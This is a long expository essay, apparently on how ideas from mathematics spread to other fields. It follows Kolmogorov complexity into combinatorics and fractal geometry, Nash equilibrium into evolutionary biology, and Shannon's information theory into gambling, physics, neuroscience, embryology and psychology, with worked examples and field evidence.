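In 2009 Robin Moser, a doctoral student in Zurich, used compression to solve a well-known problem about the Lovász local lemma. Paul Erdős and László Lovász published the lemma in 1975. They showed, roughly, that if each of many bad events is unlikely and depends on only a few others, then some outcome avoids them all. Their proof gives no efficient way to find such an outcome.

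Suppose there are n true-or-false variables and m conditions, where each condition involves k variables, forbids exactly one of their 2ᵏ settings, and shares variables with at most 2ᵏ⁻³ conditions, counting itself. Moser's procedure starts with random values and goes through the list of conditions. When it finds a violated one, it gives that condition's k variables new random values, then repairs any violated condition that shares a variable with it before moving on. Each repair can break other conditions, so it is not obvious that the procedure ever stops.

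Suppose that it has made s repairs. It has then used n + sk random bits. Now keep a log of what it did. One bit for each of the m conditions shows whether the procedure repaired it directly from the main list. Every other repair started from a neighbouring condition, so k − 3 bits identify it, and two more mark where a repair begins and ends. With n bits for the current values, the log has at most

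n + m + s(k − 1)

bits. One can recover all the random bits from the log by working backwards, because a condition needs repair only when its variables have the one forbidden setting, so the log shows what their values were before. If the random bits are incompressible, the log cannot be shorter than n + sk by more than a constant. Hence s is at most about m, and the procedure stops.

Moser gave this argument in a conference talk, and Terence Tao named the technique "entropy compression". The argument is only partly based on Kolmogorov's ideas. The proof relies on the fact that no code shortens most random strings, which follows as readily from Shannon's ideas as from Kolmogorov's. But Lance Fortnow soon wrote out a version in terms of Kolmogorov complexity.

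Other people then used the method to prove new theorems. In 2013 Louis Esperet and Aline Parreau studied how many colours are needed to colour the edges of a network so that edges that meet have different colours and no closed loop has only two colours. They proved that 4Δ − 4 colours are enough if at most Δ edges meet at any point. The best earlier bound was about 9.62Δ.

Kolmogorov complexity also turned out to be unnecessary here. Moser and Gábor Tardos published a more general theorem whose proof adds up the probabilities of the procedure's possible histories. In 2020 Matthieu Rosenfeld introduced an elementary counting method that seemed to give bounds as strong as those from entropy compression, with shorter proofs.

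### From points to sets

In 2017, Jack Lutz and Neil Lutz announced the point-to-set principle, a theorem that brought Kolmogorov complexity into fractal geometry. A line has dimension 1 and a filled square has dimension 2. Hausdorff dimension, the most common extension of this idea, gives many irregular sets a value in between. The principle expresses the dimension of a set in terms of the complexity of its individual points.

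Let K_r(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints an approximation to the point x with an error of at most 2⁻ʳ. (Each program must indicate where it ends, which changes the lengths only slightly.) The dimension of the point is the lower limit of K_r(x)/r as r grows, so it measures how many bits of program each further bit of precision requires. A typical point of the plane has dimension 2, because each further bit of precision needs one bit for each of the two coordinates. The Cantor set consists of the numbers between 0 and 1 that can be written in base 3 without the digit 1. Each base-3 digit improves the precision by log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, but takes only one bit to specify because there are two choices. A typical point of the set therefore has dimension 1/1.58, about 0.63, which is also the Hausdorff dimension of the set.

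A set that contains just one point has Hausdorff dimension 0, however complicated the point. To allow for this, the principle lets the programs consult an infinite sequence of bits, A. It states that for every set E in n-dimensional space

dim(E) = min over A of [sup over x in E of dimᴬ(x)],

where dimᴬ(x) is the dimension of x for programs that can read A, and sup means the smallest number that none of these dimensions exceeds. If E has one point, A can simply list its digits. A larger set has too many points for any single A to describe them all cheaply.

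To prove that a set has at least a certain dimension, we therefore only need to find, for every A, points in it that remain that hard to describe. Lutz and Lutz first tried this on a known theorem. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length 1 in every direction, and Roy Davies proved in 1971 that such a set in the plane must have dimension 2, even though it can have zero area. In their new proof, Lutz and Lutz choose a slope that is incompressible for programs that read A, take a segment in the set with that slope, and pick a point on it whose horizontal coordinate is incompressible even given the line. An approximation to that point needs about 2r bits.

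The method then led to new theorems. In 1954 John Marstrand had proved that the projection of a plane set onto a line has the largest dimension it could have in almost every direction. Later versions of the theorem still required the set to be reasonably well behaved (analytic). In 2018 Neil Lutz and Donald Stull proved the same conclusion without this condition for any set whose Hausdorff dimension equals its packing dimension, another standard measure. Stull later used the method to improve the known bounds on the distances between the points of a plane set.

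In 2020 Tuomas Orponen reproved the theorem about shadows without information theory and extended it to shadows cast on planes and higher-dimensional spaces. So for Shellsort, entropy compression and the theorem about shadows, a proof by compression came first and a conventional one followed. This is decent evidence that the concept helps people find proofs, though it would be better evidence if someone had counted the cases in which the conventional proof came first. There are certainly some, since the early papers on the method also prove results about sorting with stacks and queues that, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, already followed from deeper work in probability theory.

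The geometric proofs, however, use more of the theory than the Shellsort proof, which needs little beyond the fact that short programs are scarce. They also rely on a theorem, proved by Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin, that the information in x and y together equals the information in x plus the information in y given x, up to a small error. Before the theory could be applied to geometry, Jack Lutz had to define dimension for individual points. Elvira Mayordomo proved in 2002 that his definition agrees with the one in terms of program length. Lutz and Mayordomo deserve part of the credit for this application, along with Kolmogorov.

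This use may also be closer to Kolmogorov's purposes than sorting is. In his paper, he mentions the quantity of information needed to specify an object to a given accuracy, and points to a literature on this for sets in geometric spaces, to which he had contributed. K_r(x) measures nearly the same thing for a single point.

Geometers have made progress without the method on the problems it was first used on. In 2025 Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl announced a proof that Kakeya sets in three-dimensional space have dimension 3, the most famous open case at the time. Their argument is geometric and does not use Kolmogorov complexity.

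## Nash equilibrium in evolutionary biology

Kolmogorov complexity kept almost the same definition when people applied it to sorting and geometry, but Nash equilibrium changed much more when biologists adopted it. They replaced the players, the payoffs and the reason for expecting an equilibrium, then added another condition, and they did most of this without having read Nash.

### What the equilibrium was for

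John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern established game theory as a subject in a 1944 book. The book explains how two players with directly opposed interests should each play, and for larger games it concentrates on the coalitions that players might form. Nash wanted a theory of games in which everyone acts independently. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines an equilibrium point as a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every player's strategy earns the most it can against the others' strategies. A strategy may be mixed, meaning that the player chooses among several actions at random with fixed probabilities. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium. His longest example is a simplified three-person poker game, and he calls poker "the most obvious target" for the theory.

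The article does not explain how players would arrive at an equilibrium. Nash's thesis offers two explanations, which *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) discusses in detail. One assumes rational players who know the whole game and can work out what the others will do. The other, which Nash called "mass action", assumes players who learn without reasoning. Each position in the game has a large population of players, and in each round one randomly chosen member of each population plays. If the share of each population using each action becomes stable, and everyone has learned which actions have the highest payoff, nobody uses any other action. The shares then form an equilibrium, as if each population were one player with a mixed strategy.

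Applying this idea to biology requires replacing learning with inheritance and the players' preferences with numbers of offspring. Nash took neither step, and the biologists of the 1970s had little chance of seeing his unpublished thesis. The economist Reinhard Selten, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize with Nash, and the biologist Peter Hammerstein recalled that the biological use came as "a complete surprise" to most game theorists. Judging by the problem that the 1951 article states and solves, Nash did not plan this use, but it was closer to his thinking than the difference between poker players and stags suggests.

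### How biologists reached it

The American geneticist Richard Lewontin made the first serious attempt to bring game theory into evolution in 1961. He treated a whole population as a player, the changing environment as its opponent, and survival as the prize. However, the environment is not trying to win, and natural selection mostly acts between individuals. A gene that helps its carriers outbreed their neighbours can spread even if it makes the population more likely to die out. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (Grodwohl and Parker, 2023), Lewontin's analogy produced no research programme and he lost enthusiasm for it. A fair assessment of how fruitful game theory has been in biology would include this failure.

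In 1967 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton treated the individual as the player. Studying insects whose sons compete with each other for mates, he looked for an "unbeatable" proportion of sons, meaning that no mother could do better by producing a different one. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, note that Hamilton mentioned game theory as a possible framework but cited no work on it.

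George Price, an American who was not primarily a biologist, then wrote a long manuscript about why stags with dangerous antlers seldom kill each other. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz had popularized the usual answer, that restraint helps the species survive. Price argued that restraint could benefit the individual if opponents retaliate against dangerous attacks. He sent the manuscript to *Nature* in 1968, where the referee was John Maynard Smith, a British biologist and former aircraft engineer. Maynard Smith liked the idea but thought the paper far too long. Price set it aside to work on other problems. Maynard Smith meanwhile worked out a formal definition, and was surprised to find that Price had never published his paper. They published "The Logic of Animal Conflict" together in 1973.

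The main part of this paper is a computer simulation of contests between five strategies, including "retaliator", which fights dangerously only if its opponent does so first. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that retaliator was stable, but other researchers soon questioned whether their numbers supported this. The paper cites no work on game theory, and Maynard Smith replied "Who is Nash?" when somebody asked why he never cited Nash.

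The rediscovery was less independent than the reply suggests. Sigmund (2005), in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*, reports that Maynard Smith owned *Games and Decisions*, a well-known textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. Price knew the Cold War literature on deterrence, which was probably the source of the idea of retaliation. Maynard Smith and Price therefore had the concepts of strategy and payoff from earlier game theory, even if they did not take their equilibrium directly from Nash.

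### The evolutionarily stable strategy

An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is one that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. Let W(J, I) be the average payoff to an animal that plays J against an opponent that plays I. Biologists measure the payoff in fitness, which is roughly the expected number of surviving offspring. Then I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J,

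W(I, I) ≥ W(J, I), and

if W(I, I) = W(J, I), then W(I, J) > W(J, J).

The top line is Nash's condition, applied to a population in which everyone plays strategy I. A rare mutant mostly meets I, so it cannot spread if it does worse than I in those encounters. The bottom line covers a mutant that does equally well in them. Such a mutant can become more common by chance and then start to meet others of its kind. To keep it out, strategy I must do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself.

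An example in Nash's article shows why biologists needed the extra condition. Two players each choose A or B. Each earns 1 if both choose A, and 0 otherwise. If everyone plays B, nobody gains by changing alone, so B against B is a Nash equilibrium. But a mutant that plays A loses nothing against B players and earns 1 whenever it meets another A player, so A can take over. Nash called this equilibrium "an example of instability", but he did not turn the remark into a general condition.

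The standard illustration of an ESS is the hawk-dove game, which Maynard Smith simplified from the simulation a few years later. Two animals compete for a prize worth 4 units of fitness. A hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury that lowers its fitness by 10. A dove displays, but retreats if attacked. Two hawks are equally likely to win, so each gets (4 − 10)/2 = −3 on average. Two doves share the prize. The table gives the payoff to the animal named on the left.

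| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk earns −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p on average, and a dove earns 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p. These are equal when p = 0.4, where each type earns 1.2. In a population of only doves, everyone would earn 2, but a single hawk would earn 4, so hawks would spread. Restraint can therefore persist without being best for the species.

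The 40% can mean that four animals in ten are always hawks, or that every animal plays hawk four times in ten. In the second case, any mutant does as well against the majority as the majority does against itself, so only the extra condition can exclude it. Suppose the mutant plays hawk with probability q. The 40% strategy earns 5(0.4 − q)² more against this mutant than the mutant earns against itself. That is positive unless q is 0.4, so the 40% strategy is an ESS.

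These calculations identify a resting point but do not describe how a population gets there. In 1978 Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker supplied the replicator dynamics, a set of equations in which each strategy grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. For the hawk-dove game, the share of hawks changes at the rate

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2 − 5p).

This is positive when p is below 0.4 and negative when p is above it, so the population moves towards 40% hawks from either side. If there are no hawks, p stays at zero even though hawks would do well, because under these equations a strategy can spread only if part of the population already uses it.

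### What happened in the field

A modeller can make almost any behaviour an equilibrium by inventing the right payoffs, so a test matters only if its payoffs come from measurement or from known facts about reproduction.

Hamilton's sex-ratio prediction leaves the least room for adjustment because it depends only on the number of mothers. Suppose n unrelated female wasps lay equal numbers of eggs in the same fig or host insect, and the offspring mate there before the daughters leave. Hamilton calculated that each mother's unbeatable proportion of sons is (n − 1)/2n, which is 25% for two mothers and approaches 50% as n increases. For one mother it is zero, which means she should produce only enough sons to fertilise her daughters.

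One can check the figure for two mothers who lay 20 eggs each. A mother's grandchildren come from her own daughters and from the females with whom her sons mate. If both mothers produce 5 sons and 15 daughters, each has 15 daughters and her sons get half of the 30 matings, for a total of 30. If one mother changes to 6 sons, she gets 14 + (6/11 × 29), or about 29.8, and changing to 4 sons also gives her about 29.8. Neither mother can gain by changing alone. (In wasps, where sons come from unfertilised eggs, inbreeding lowers the figure for two mothers to about 21%.)

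In 1980 John Werren tested this reasoning on *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays its eggs on fly pupae. Females that had a host to themselves produced only about 9% sons. He then let a second female use the same host. If the first female has left 2 sons and 18 daughters, a second with only 2 eggs to add should make both of them sons, since they can expect half of the 18 matings. If she adds 20 eggs, 4 sons are best. Werren found that second females with relatively small broods produced mostly sons, and that the proportion fell as their broods grew, although individual broods varied a good deal. In 1985 Allen Herre reported that fig wasps in Panama also produced a higher proportion of sons when more mothers shared a fig. This evidence is impressive because the formula has no payoff that the researchers could adjust.

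Jane Brockmann, Alan Grafen and Richard Dawkins had to estimate payoffs from records of individual animals. Brockmann had spent years watching golden digger wasps, whose females dig burrows, stock them with prey and lay eggs there. Two females sometimes stock the same burrow and fight when they meet, and only one lays an egg in it. In their 1979 paper, they first assumed that founding a burrow and joining another wasp's burrow were alternative strategies in equilibrium. Both should have been equally successful, but founders did about twice as well as joiners, so the researchers rejected the model.

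They next supposed that a wasp either digs a burrow or enters an existing one without being able to tell whether another wasp is still using it. Entering saves work if the burrow is abandoned, but it brings less benefit when many other wasps do the same. In New Hampshire, wasps laid about 0.96 eggs per 100 hours after digging and 0.84 after entering, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The revised model did not fit a second population in Michigan. Grodwohl and Parker rightly praise the researchers for stating a hypothesis clearly enough to reject it. But the researchers devised the revised model after seeing the first one fail, so its success in New Hampshire is weaker evidence than the success of a formula published in advance.

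Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively found a case with no stable mixture. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males hold large territories and take females from blue males. Yellow males look like females and mate secretly inside the orange males' territories, but blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow males out. Each type therefore beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. From 1990 to 1995 Sinervo and Lively mapped the territories and estimated each male's success from the females living near him. Blue was common early in the study, then orange increased, then yellow, and by the end blue had recovered.

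The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains why rock-paper-scissors has a Nash equilibrium but no ESS. The equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time, but a mutant that always plays rock ties on average with the majority and ties with itself, so the equilibrium fails the extra condition for an ESS. Maynard Smith was delighted with the lizards that seem to play this game and, according to Sigmund, exclaimed, "They have read my book!" The six years of lizard data cover only about one cycle, which could have had some other cause. The estimates of mating success are better evidence, because they show each colour at an advantage when the colour it beats was common.

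Maynard Smith showed in 1974 that animals might use an arbitrary difference, such as who arrived first, to settle a contest without fighting. In the hawk-dove game above, suppose each animal owns the territory in half of its contests, and plays hawk as owner and dove as intruder. These animals earn 2 on average against each other. A mutant that always played hawk would earn only 0.5 against them, and one that always played dove would earn 1, so neither could invade. But the opposite rule, under which intruders always win, is just as stable, and the payoffs don't favour either rule.

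In 1978 Nick Davies tested the idea on speckled wood butterflies, whose males defend patches of sunlight on the forest floor. He caught an owner in a net, waited for another male to settle in the patch, and released the first. The new owner won every time. But later observers found that an owner who had left temporarily usually recaptured his patch when he returned. An experiment in a large cage also showed that males persisted longer if they had recently met females near the territory. Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners generally win because they are stronger or have more reason to fight, not because animals follow an arbitrary rule.

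Maynard Smith and Price's explanation for restraint has also not held up very well. In the hawk-dove game, raising the value of the prize from 4 to 12 while keeping the loss from injury at 10 makes hawk the best strategy against any opponent. Animals should therefore fight dangerously when a loser would have little chance of reproducing later. Young honeybee queens, only one of whom can inherit the colony, fight to the death. Male fig wasps also injure each other more severely in species where fewer females emerge from each fig. Leimar and McNamara argue that such future prospects, more than the threat of retaliation, determine how animals fight. Biologists thus kept the formalism and used it to replace the original explanation with a better one.

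### Fisher's argument came first

In 1930, twenty years before Nash's thesis, the British statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher explained why most species produce about as many males as females. If a population has four females for every male, the average male has four times as many offspring as the average female, because every offspring has one father and one mother. Parents who produce extra sons then have more grandchildren, and sons become more common until the advantage disappears at equal numbers. Carl Düsing had published a version of this argument in 1884. The argument contains all the essentials of a biological equilibrium, including that the best mix of sons and daughters depends on what other parents produce.

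This makes it hard to claim that biologists could not have thought of the idea without Nash. But Fisher had solved one problem without stating a method for others. In 1971 the American biologist Robert Trivers complained in a letter to Geoff Parker that someone would have to formulate working rules for selection acting on several individuals at once. Maynard Smith and Price did this two years later. By 1979 Maynard Smith could list eight problems to which people had applied game theory, including animal dispersal, conflicts over parental care and how plants divide their resources. Sigmund writes in *The Emergence of Evolutionary Stability* that the ESS "soon grew far beyond its original purpose", and in this respect the biologists' formalism was fruitful in its own right.

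The precursors weaken the case for Nash's influence, but they also suggest that his concept captures something real. Düsing and Fisher reached a special case of the equilibrium from facts about inheritance, without any theory of games. The French economist Augustin Cournot had reached another in 1838 by analysing competition between two firms. This convergence is the same kind of evidence as the agreement between Turing's and Church's definitions of computability.

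Some of Nash's mathematics also applies directly to animal contests. When two animals from one population meet and cannot tell which is "player one", both must be using the same strategy on average. The 1951 article proves that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects the game's symmetries, so such a contest always has an equilibrium in which both animals use the same strategy, although that strategy need not be an ESS.

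### Whether genes can reach the equilibrium

The ESS calculations treat offspring as copies of their parents. This is not true of sexual species, and the difference can keep a population away from the predicted equilibrium. Suppose that only animals with two different versions of a gene, A and a, play the best strategy. Even if the whole population consists of such animals, on average half of their offspring will inherit two copies of the same version and so won't play that strategy. In the 1960s Patrick Moran found that when a trait depends on two genes, selection can even lower average fitness. Lewontin reported in the 1970s that the results of ESS analysis "rarely" matched stable equilibria in genetic models.

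Maynard Smith answered that biologists would never know the detailed genetics of animal behaviour, and that his method was "a bit hand-waving" but the best available. That justifies using the method but does not show that its results are correct. Hammerstein and Selten gave a better answer. They compared a population to a streetcar, which may stop for a while when the existing genes reach a balance, until a new mutation sets it moving again. They proved for a standard two-gene model that if no mutation can change the population's behaviour any further, that behaviour is a Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not guarantee that the population will ever reach that point, or that the right mutations will appear in time.

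The genes sometimes matter less than one would expect. Eric Charnov and Jim Bull simulated several systems of sex determination and found that the gene frequencies settled at different values depending on where they started, but the population always ended up with equal numbers of males and females. In other cases the genes probably do matter. Hammerstein and Susan Riechert found that an ESS model closely fitted territorial fights among desert grassland spiders, but not fights among spiders of the same species living beside water. They suggested that interbreeding with spiders from elsewhere had kept the second population from adapting fully, and later studies found genetic differences between the populations and a high rate of interbreeding. Their explanation was a better defence than the one Brockmann and her colleagues had for the wasps in Michigan, because other researchers could check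 it.

### The return to economics

In the preface to his 1982 book, Maynard Smith called it a paradox that game theory had proved easier to apply to biology than to economics. Animals do not have to reason their way to an equilibrium, and their payoffs can all be measured on the same scale, fitness. Economists were slow to see what they could learn from this work. Some tried to show Maynard Smith that he was only doing ordinary game theory under another name. Hammerstein, who persuaded both Maynard Smith and Selten to supervise his doctorate, says Selten was the first economist Maynard Smith met who did not try to show him this. Grodwohl and Parker think that the biological version of game theory mainly influenced economics after the early 1980s, perhaps because of the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod and Hamilton used to study cooperation.

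Economists hoped that evolutionary game theory would help with a weakness of Nash's definition. Many games have several equilibria, and the definition gives no reason to expect one over another. The extra condition for an ESS removes some of them, such as the one in which everyone plays B. The dynamic version also suits people who learn by imitation. If people tend to copy those who are doing better than average, successful actions can spread through a society in the same way as inherited behaviour. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that researchers soon had several competing definitions of stability. In some of the dynamic models, people also keep using actions that are worse than an alternative whatever anyone else does.

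In the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published, the Swedish economist Jörgen Weibull proved that if a population of imitators settles into a dynamically stable state, that state is a Nash equilibrium. He presented the result as a way to make Nash's mass-action passage precise. Nash wrote that passage in 1950, but hardly anyone knew of it until a few years before the seminar, so economists had taken the same interpretation from biology.

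## Shannon's information theory outside engineering

Shannon's formulas usually moved to new fields unchanged, whereas biologists had to replace most parts of Nash equilibrium before they could use it. People in the new fields still needed their own reasons for using Shannon's formulas, because his main theorem assumes a sender who can choose a code. Gamblers, physicists, biologists and psychologists all tried the same formulas, so we can compare their results. The comparison leaves out cryptography because Shannon worked on secrecy himself and that use was planned.

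### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated communication as the problem of reproducing in one place a message that somebody has chosen in another. Suppose a private wire reports the winner of each game between two equally matched baseball teams, but noise makes 40% of the reports wrong. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures the uncertainty about the winner. Before a report arrives, it is 1 bit. Afterwards, the team named in the report has a 60% chance of having won, and the entropy is

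−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.971 bits.

The report therefore reduces the uncertainty by about 0.029 bits on average. This reduction is the mutual information between the report and the result. A channel's capacity is the highest mutual information between input and output that a sender can achieve by choosing how often to use each symbol. On this wire, using the two symbols equally often achieves this maximum, so the capacity is also about 0.029 bits per symbol.

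The capacity of 0.029 bits per symbol matters because of Shannon's noisy-channel coding theorem, which shows that suitable codes can make errors very rare at any rate below capacity. A million symbols on this very noisy wire can therefore carry almost 29,000 binary digits with hardly any mistakes, as long as the sender encodes long blocks of digits together. If no sender does this, the theorem is no reason to care about the 0.029.

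### Kelly's gambler

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, noticed that engineers were applying Shannon's rate to systems that don't use coding. Some designed radar detectors to maximise the rate, although nobody can encode the echo from an aircraft. Kelly called this unjustified without further analysis, and looked for a situation in which the rate matters even without a code.

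He found one in a gambler who gets the reports from the wire while bookmakers still offer even odds. If the gambler stakes everything each time, his average winnings grow by 20% a bet, but he has only a 0.6% chance of not being broke after ten bets. Suppose he stakes a fixed fraction f of his capital instead. A win multiplies his capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so in the long run the number of times it doubles per bet is

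G = 0.6 log₂(1 + f) + 0.4 log₂(1 − f).

G is highest, at about 0.029, when f is 0.2. His capital then typically grows by 2% a bet, or about 7.5-fold over a hundred bets. If he stakes 40%, G falls slightly below zero and he slowly loses his money, although every bet is in his favour. Kelly showed that a gambler who stakes the best fraction will eventually get ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fraction, and stay ahead.

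The growth rate equals the information the gambler receives. With f = 0.2, the factors 1 + f and 1 − f are 2 × 0.6 and 2 × 0.4, so G becomes 1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4, the same calculation as for the wire. Kelly proved that this equality holds for any number of outcomes at fair odds.

Kelly used Shannon's formula for the rate but not the coding theorem. His logarithm comes from reinvestment, because returns multiply from bet to bet and logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. He also described the limits of the result. If the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should stake the whole dollar every time. If the bookmaker's cut reduced the return on a winning dollar from $2 to $1.60, the gambler should not bet at all, and his 0.029 bits would be worth nothing to him. Kelly thanked Shannon for his help, but Kelly himself found the new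 meaning for the rate and proved it correct.

### Jaynes and maximum entropy

In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), the American physicist Edwin Jaynes used entropy to choose probabilities. He argued that people who know only a few averages should adopt the probabilities that match those averages and otherwise have the greatest possible entropy, because any other choice would assume something they do not know.

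Jaynes later illustrated the rule with a die. Suppose we know only that its rolls average 4.5, rather than the 3.5 expected of a fair die. Many sets of probabilities have this average. Under the rule, we choose the set with the most entropy, which gives the faces from 1 to 6 probabilities of about 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347, each about 1.45 times the one before. If we replace the faces with the energy levels of a molecule and the average roll with its average energy, the probability falls by a constant factor for each equal step up in energy. This is the Boltzmann distribution, the basis of statistical mechanics, which explains heat and pressure by the motion of molecules.

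Ludwig Boltzmann and J. Willard Gibbs had worked out these rules long before 1948, and their entropy has the same formula as Shannon's apart from a constant. Jaynes therefore rederived known physics. He took from Shannon the proof that no other formula meets a few plausible requirements for a measure of uncertainty, such as that the uncertainties of independent events should add up. *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* presents this as a conceptual shift because it lets physicists interpret statistical mechanics as a form of inference.

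Jaynes claimed that this justified the usual rules "independently of any physical argument", and even of experiment. If the results disagreed with measurements, they would still be the best estimates from the information available. Critics reply that a gas's pressure doesn't depend on what anybody knows about it, so physicists still have to explain why estimates based on ignorance turn out right. Suppose the die lands only on 4 and 5, equally often. Its average is 4.5, but the rule made 6 the most likely face. A follower of Jaynes would say that something else must constrain the die and that we should add it to what we know. This is sensible advice for making estimates, but it means no failure ever counts against the rule.

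Somebody also has to list the possible states before applying the rule, and a different list gives different probabilities. Jaynes left the choice of list to physics. That seems right, but it means that the list explains much of the Boltzmann distribution's agreement with experiment. Later uses are better evidence for maximum entropy. In 1967 the geophysicist John Burg used it to estimate which frequencies are present in a short record, and in the 1970s astronomers began to use it to reconstruct images from incomplete data. These were new problems, and people could check the method on signals and images they already knew.

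### The fly's eye

Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, studied cells that receive signals from the photoreceptors of a fly's compound eye. The voltage of these cells varies smoothly with contrast (how much brighter or darker a spot is than its background), but only within a limited range, so the question is how a cell should use that range.

Suppose a cell has four responses that the next cell can tell apart, and each response covers a quarter of the range of possible contrasts. If contrasts in these quarters occur in nature with frequencies 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, the responses have an entropy of 1.81 bits. Moving the boundaries so that each response occurs equally often raises the entropy to 2 bits, the maximum for four responses. With many fine response levels, equalizing their frequencies makes the response curve steep where contrasts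 are common and flat where they are rare. The response to each contrast, as a fraction of the full response range, should equal the fraction of natural contrasts that are lower.

Laughlin measured contrasts in natural scenes, recorded the cells' responses, and found that the response curve approximately matched the one predicted from the scenes. He needed only the elementary fact that entropy is greatest when all responses are equally common. But it was a good test, because the scene measurements fully determined the predicted curve.

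The calculation assumes that all response levels are equally reliable and that efficiency is good for the fly. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, admits that it is unclear what an animal loses by being inefficient. He suggests there may be a bottleneck, since human photoreceptors collect more than five million bits a second, while people are estimated to perceive only around 40 or 50 bits a second. He also argues that efficiency predicts how the mammalian retina processes space, time and colour.

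### Position in the fruit-fly embryo

Biologists have spoken of "positional information" since 1969, when Lewis Wolpert used the term for whatever lets a cell in an embryo develop according to its position. Dubuis, Tkačik and colleagues (2012), in *Positional information, in bits*, measured it in fruit flies. They stained embryos to show the proteins made by four "gap genes", which help lay out the body's segments. They then calculated how much the level of each protein reduces uncertainty about a nucleus's position along the middle 80% of the embryo.

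The measurements gave 2.26 bits for the gap gene *hunchback*, 1.95 for *Krüppel*, 1.84 for *giant* and 1.75 for *knirps*. In the conventional picture, each gap gene is on in some regions and off in others, which would limit it to 1 bit. Intermediate levels must therefore be reproducible enough to carry information too.

Together, the four genes fix a nucleus's position to within about 1% of the embryo's length. Dubuis and colleagues found the same precision in the stripes and the furrow that form later. Labeling each of the roughly 58 nuclei in a row uniquely would take 5.9 bits, and they estimated that the four genes together provide 4.57 bits by one method and 4.97 by another. *Scale invariance in early embryonic development* gives about 4.2. The length of embryo considered may explain part of the difference, because an error of 1% corresponds to 4.6 bits over the whole embryo but only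 4.3 over the middle 80%.

The theory also predicts that if the genes convey as much information as a limited supply of molecules allows, the error in position should be about the same all along the embryo. It is, even though each gene is precise only in certain places. *Information flow and optimization in transcriptional control (2007)* had already examined a single link in the network, from the protein Bicoid to Hunchback. The measured information was 1.5 bits, about 90% of the theoretical maximum.

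Sokolowski, Gregor and colleagues (2023), in *Deriving a genetic regulatory network from an optimization principle*, went much further by simulating the whole network and choosing more than 50 unknown parameters to maximise positional information, instead of fitting them to the fly. Their best network reached about 4.2 bits and closely resembled the real one, though some details of *giant* and *hunchback* were wrong. They had started the search near the real pattern, then removed this bias to check that they had found a true optimum. Other networks may do equally well. *From the possible to the optimal* (2026) describes a different search method that reliably found model networks with about 4.4 bits. If there are many such networks, efficiency alone cannot explain why the fly has its particular one.

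These biologists and physicists used mutual information without the coding theorem, because an embryo develops only once and its cells cannot wait for a long message. Dubuis and colleagues justify using mutual information by Shannon's proof that no other measure meets his requirements. Kelly would probably have wanted more. The stronger justification is that the bits correspond to an error in position, and the embryo then builds its body with the same precision.

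### Psychology

In 1952 the British psychologist W. E. Hick timed how long people took to press the right key when one of several lamps lit up. The time rose roughly in proportion to log₂(n + 1), where n is the number of lamps. So going from three lamps to seven added about as much time as going from one to three. A year later Ray Hyman varied how often each lamp lit up, and found that the average time rose with the entropy. Crump Lab's *PSYC 2530*, a set of lecture slides, calls the Hick-Hyman law a promising early demonstration. The law suggested that the mind is a channel with a fixed capacity.

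The law turned out to depend on the task. In a 1959 experiment by J. A. Leonard, a vibration under a fingertip showed which finger to press, and reaction time hardly rose as the number of choices increased beyond two. Long practice could also remove the difference in reaction time between two choices and four. Donald Laming, whose 1968 book explained reaction times by information theory, wrote in 2001 that "this idea does not work."

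George Miller's 1956 article on "the magical number seven" tested another possible capacity, a fixed number of bits that short-term memory can hold. People could repeat about nine binary digits, which is 9 bits, and about five words from a list of 1,000, which is roughly 50 bits. Memory span therefore depends mainly on the number of items, or "chunks" as Miller called them. One volunteer learned to recode binary digits in groups of five and could then repeat 40 of them. Shannon asked for this kind of experimental test in the same year. Information theory was useful here because it supplied a definite hypothesis to reject.

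Other psychologists borrowed only the theory's vocabulary. In 1961 Shannon's colleague John Pierce described much of what he had read as "a mere association of new terms with old and vague ideas" (quoted in Mind Hacks' *information theory and psychology*, 2016).

The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce, who had attended seminars on information theory at MIT in the early 1950s, explained in 2003 why its use in psychology had faded. In Shannon's theory the symbols are interchangeable, so an engineer can swap the codes for two equally common letters without changing anything important. But in psychology the particular stimuli matter. Four tones of almost the same pitch have the same entropy as four widely spaced ones, but listeners confuse the close ones far more often. Their answers also depend on the previous tone, especially when the two are similar. Luce also cited Laming's objection that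 channel capacity concerns long strings of signals, while a typical experiment presents one at a time.

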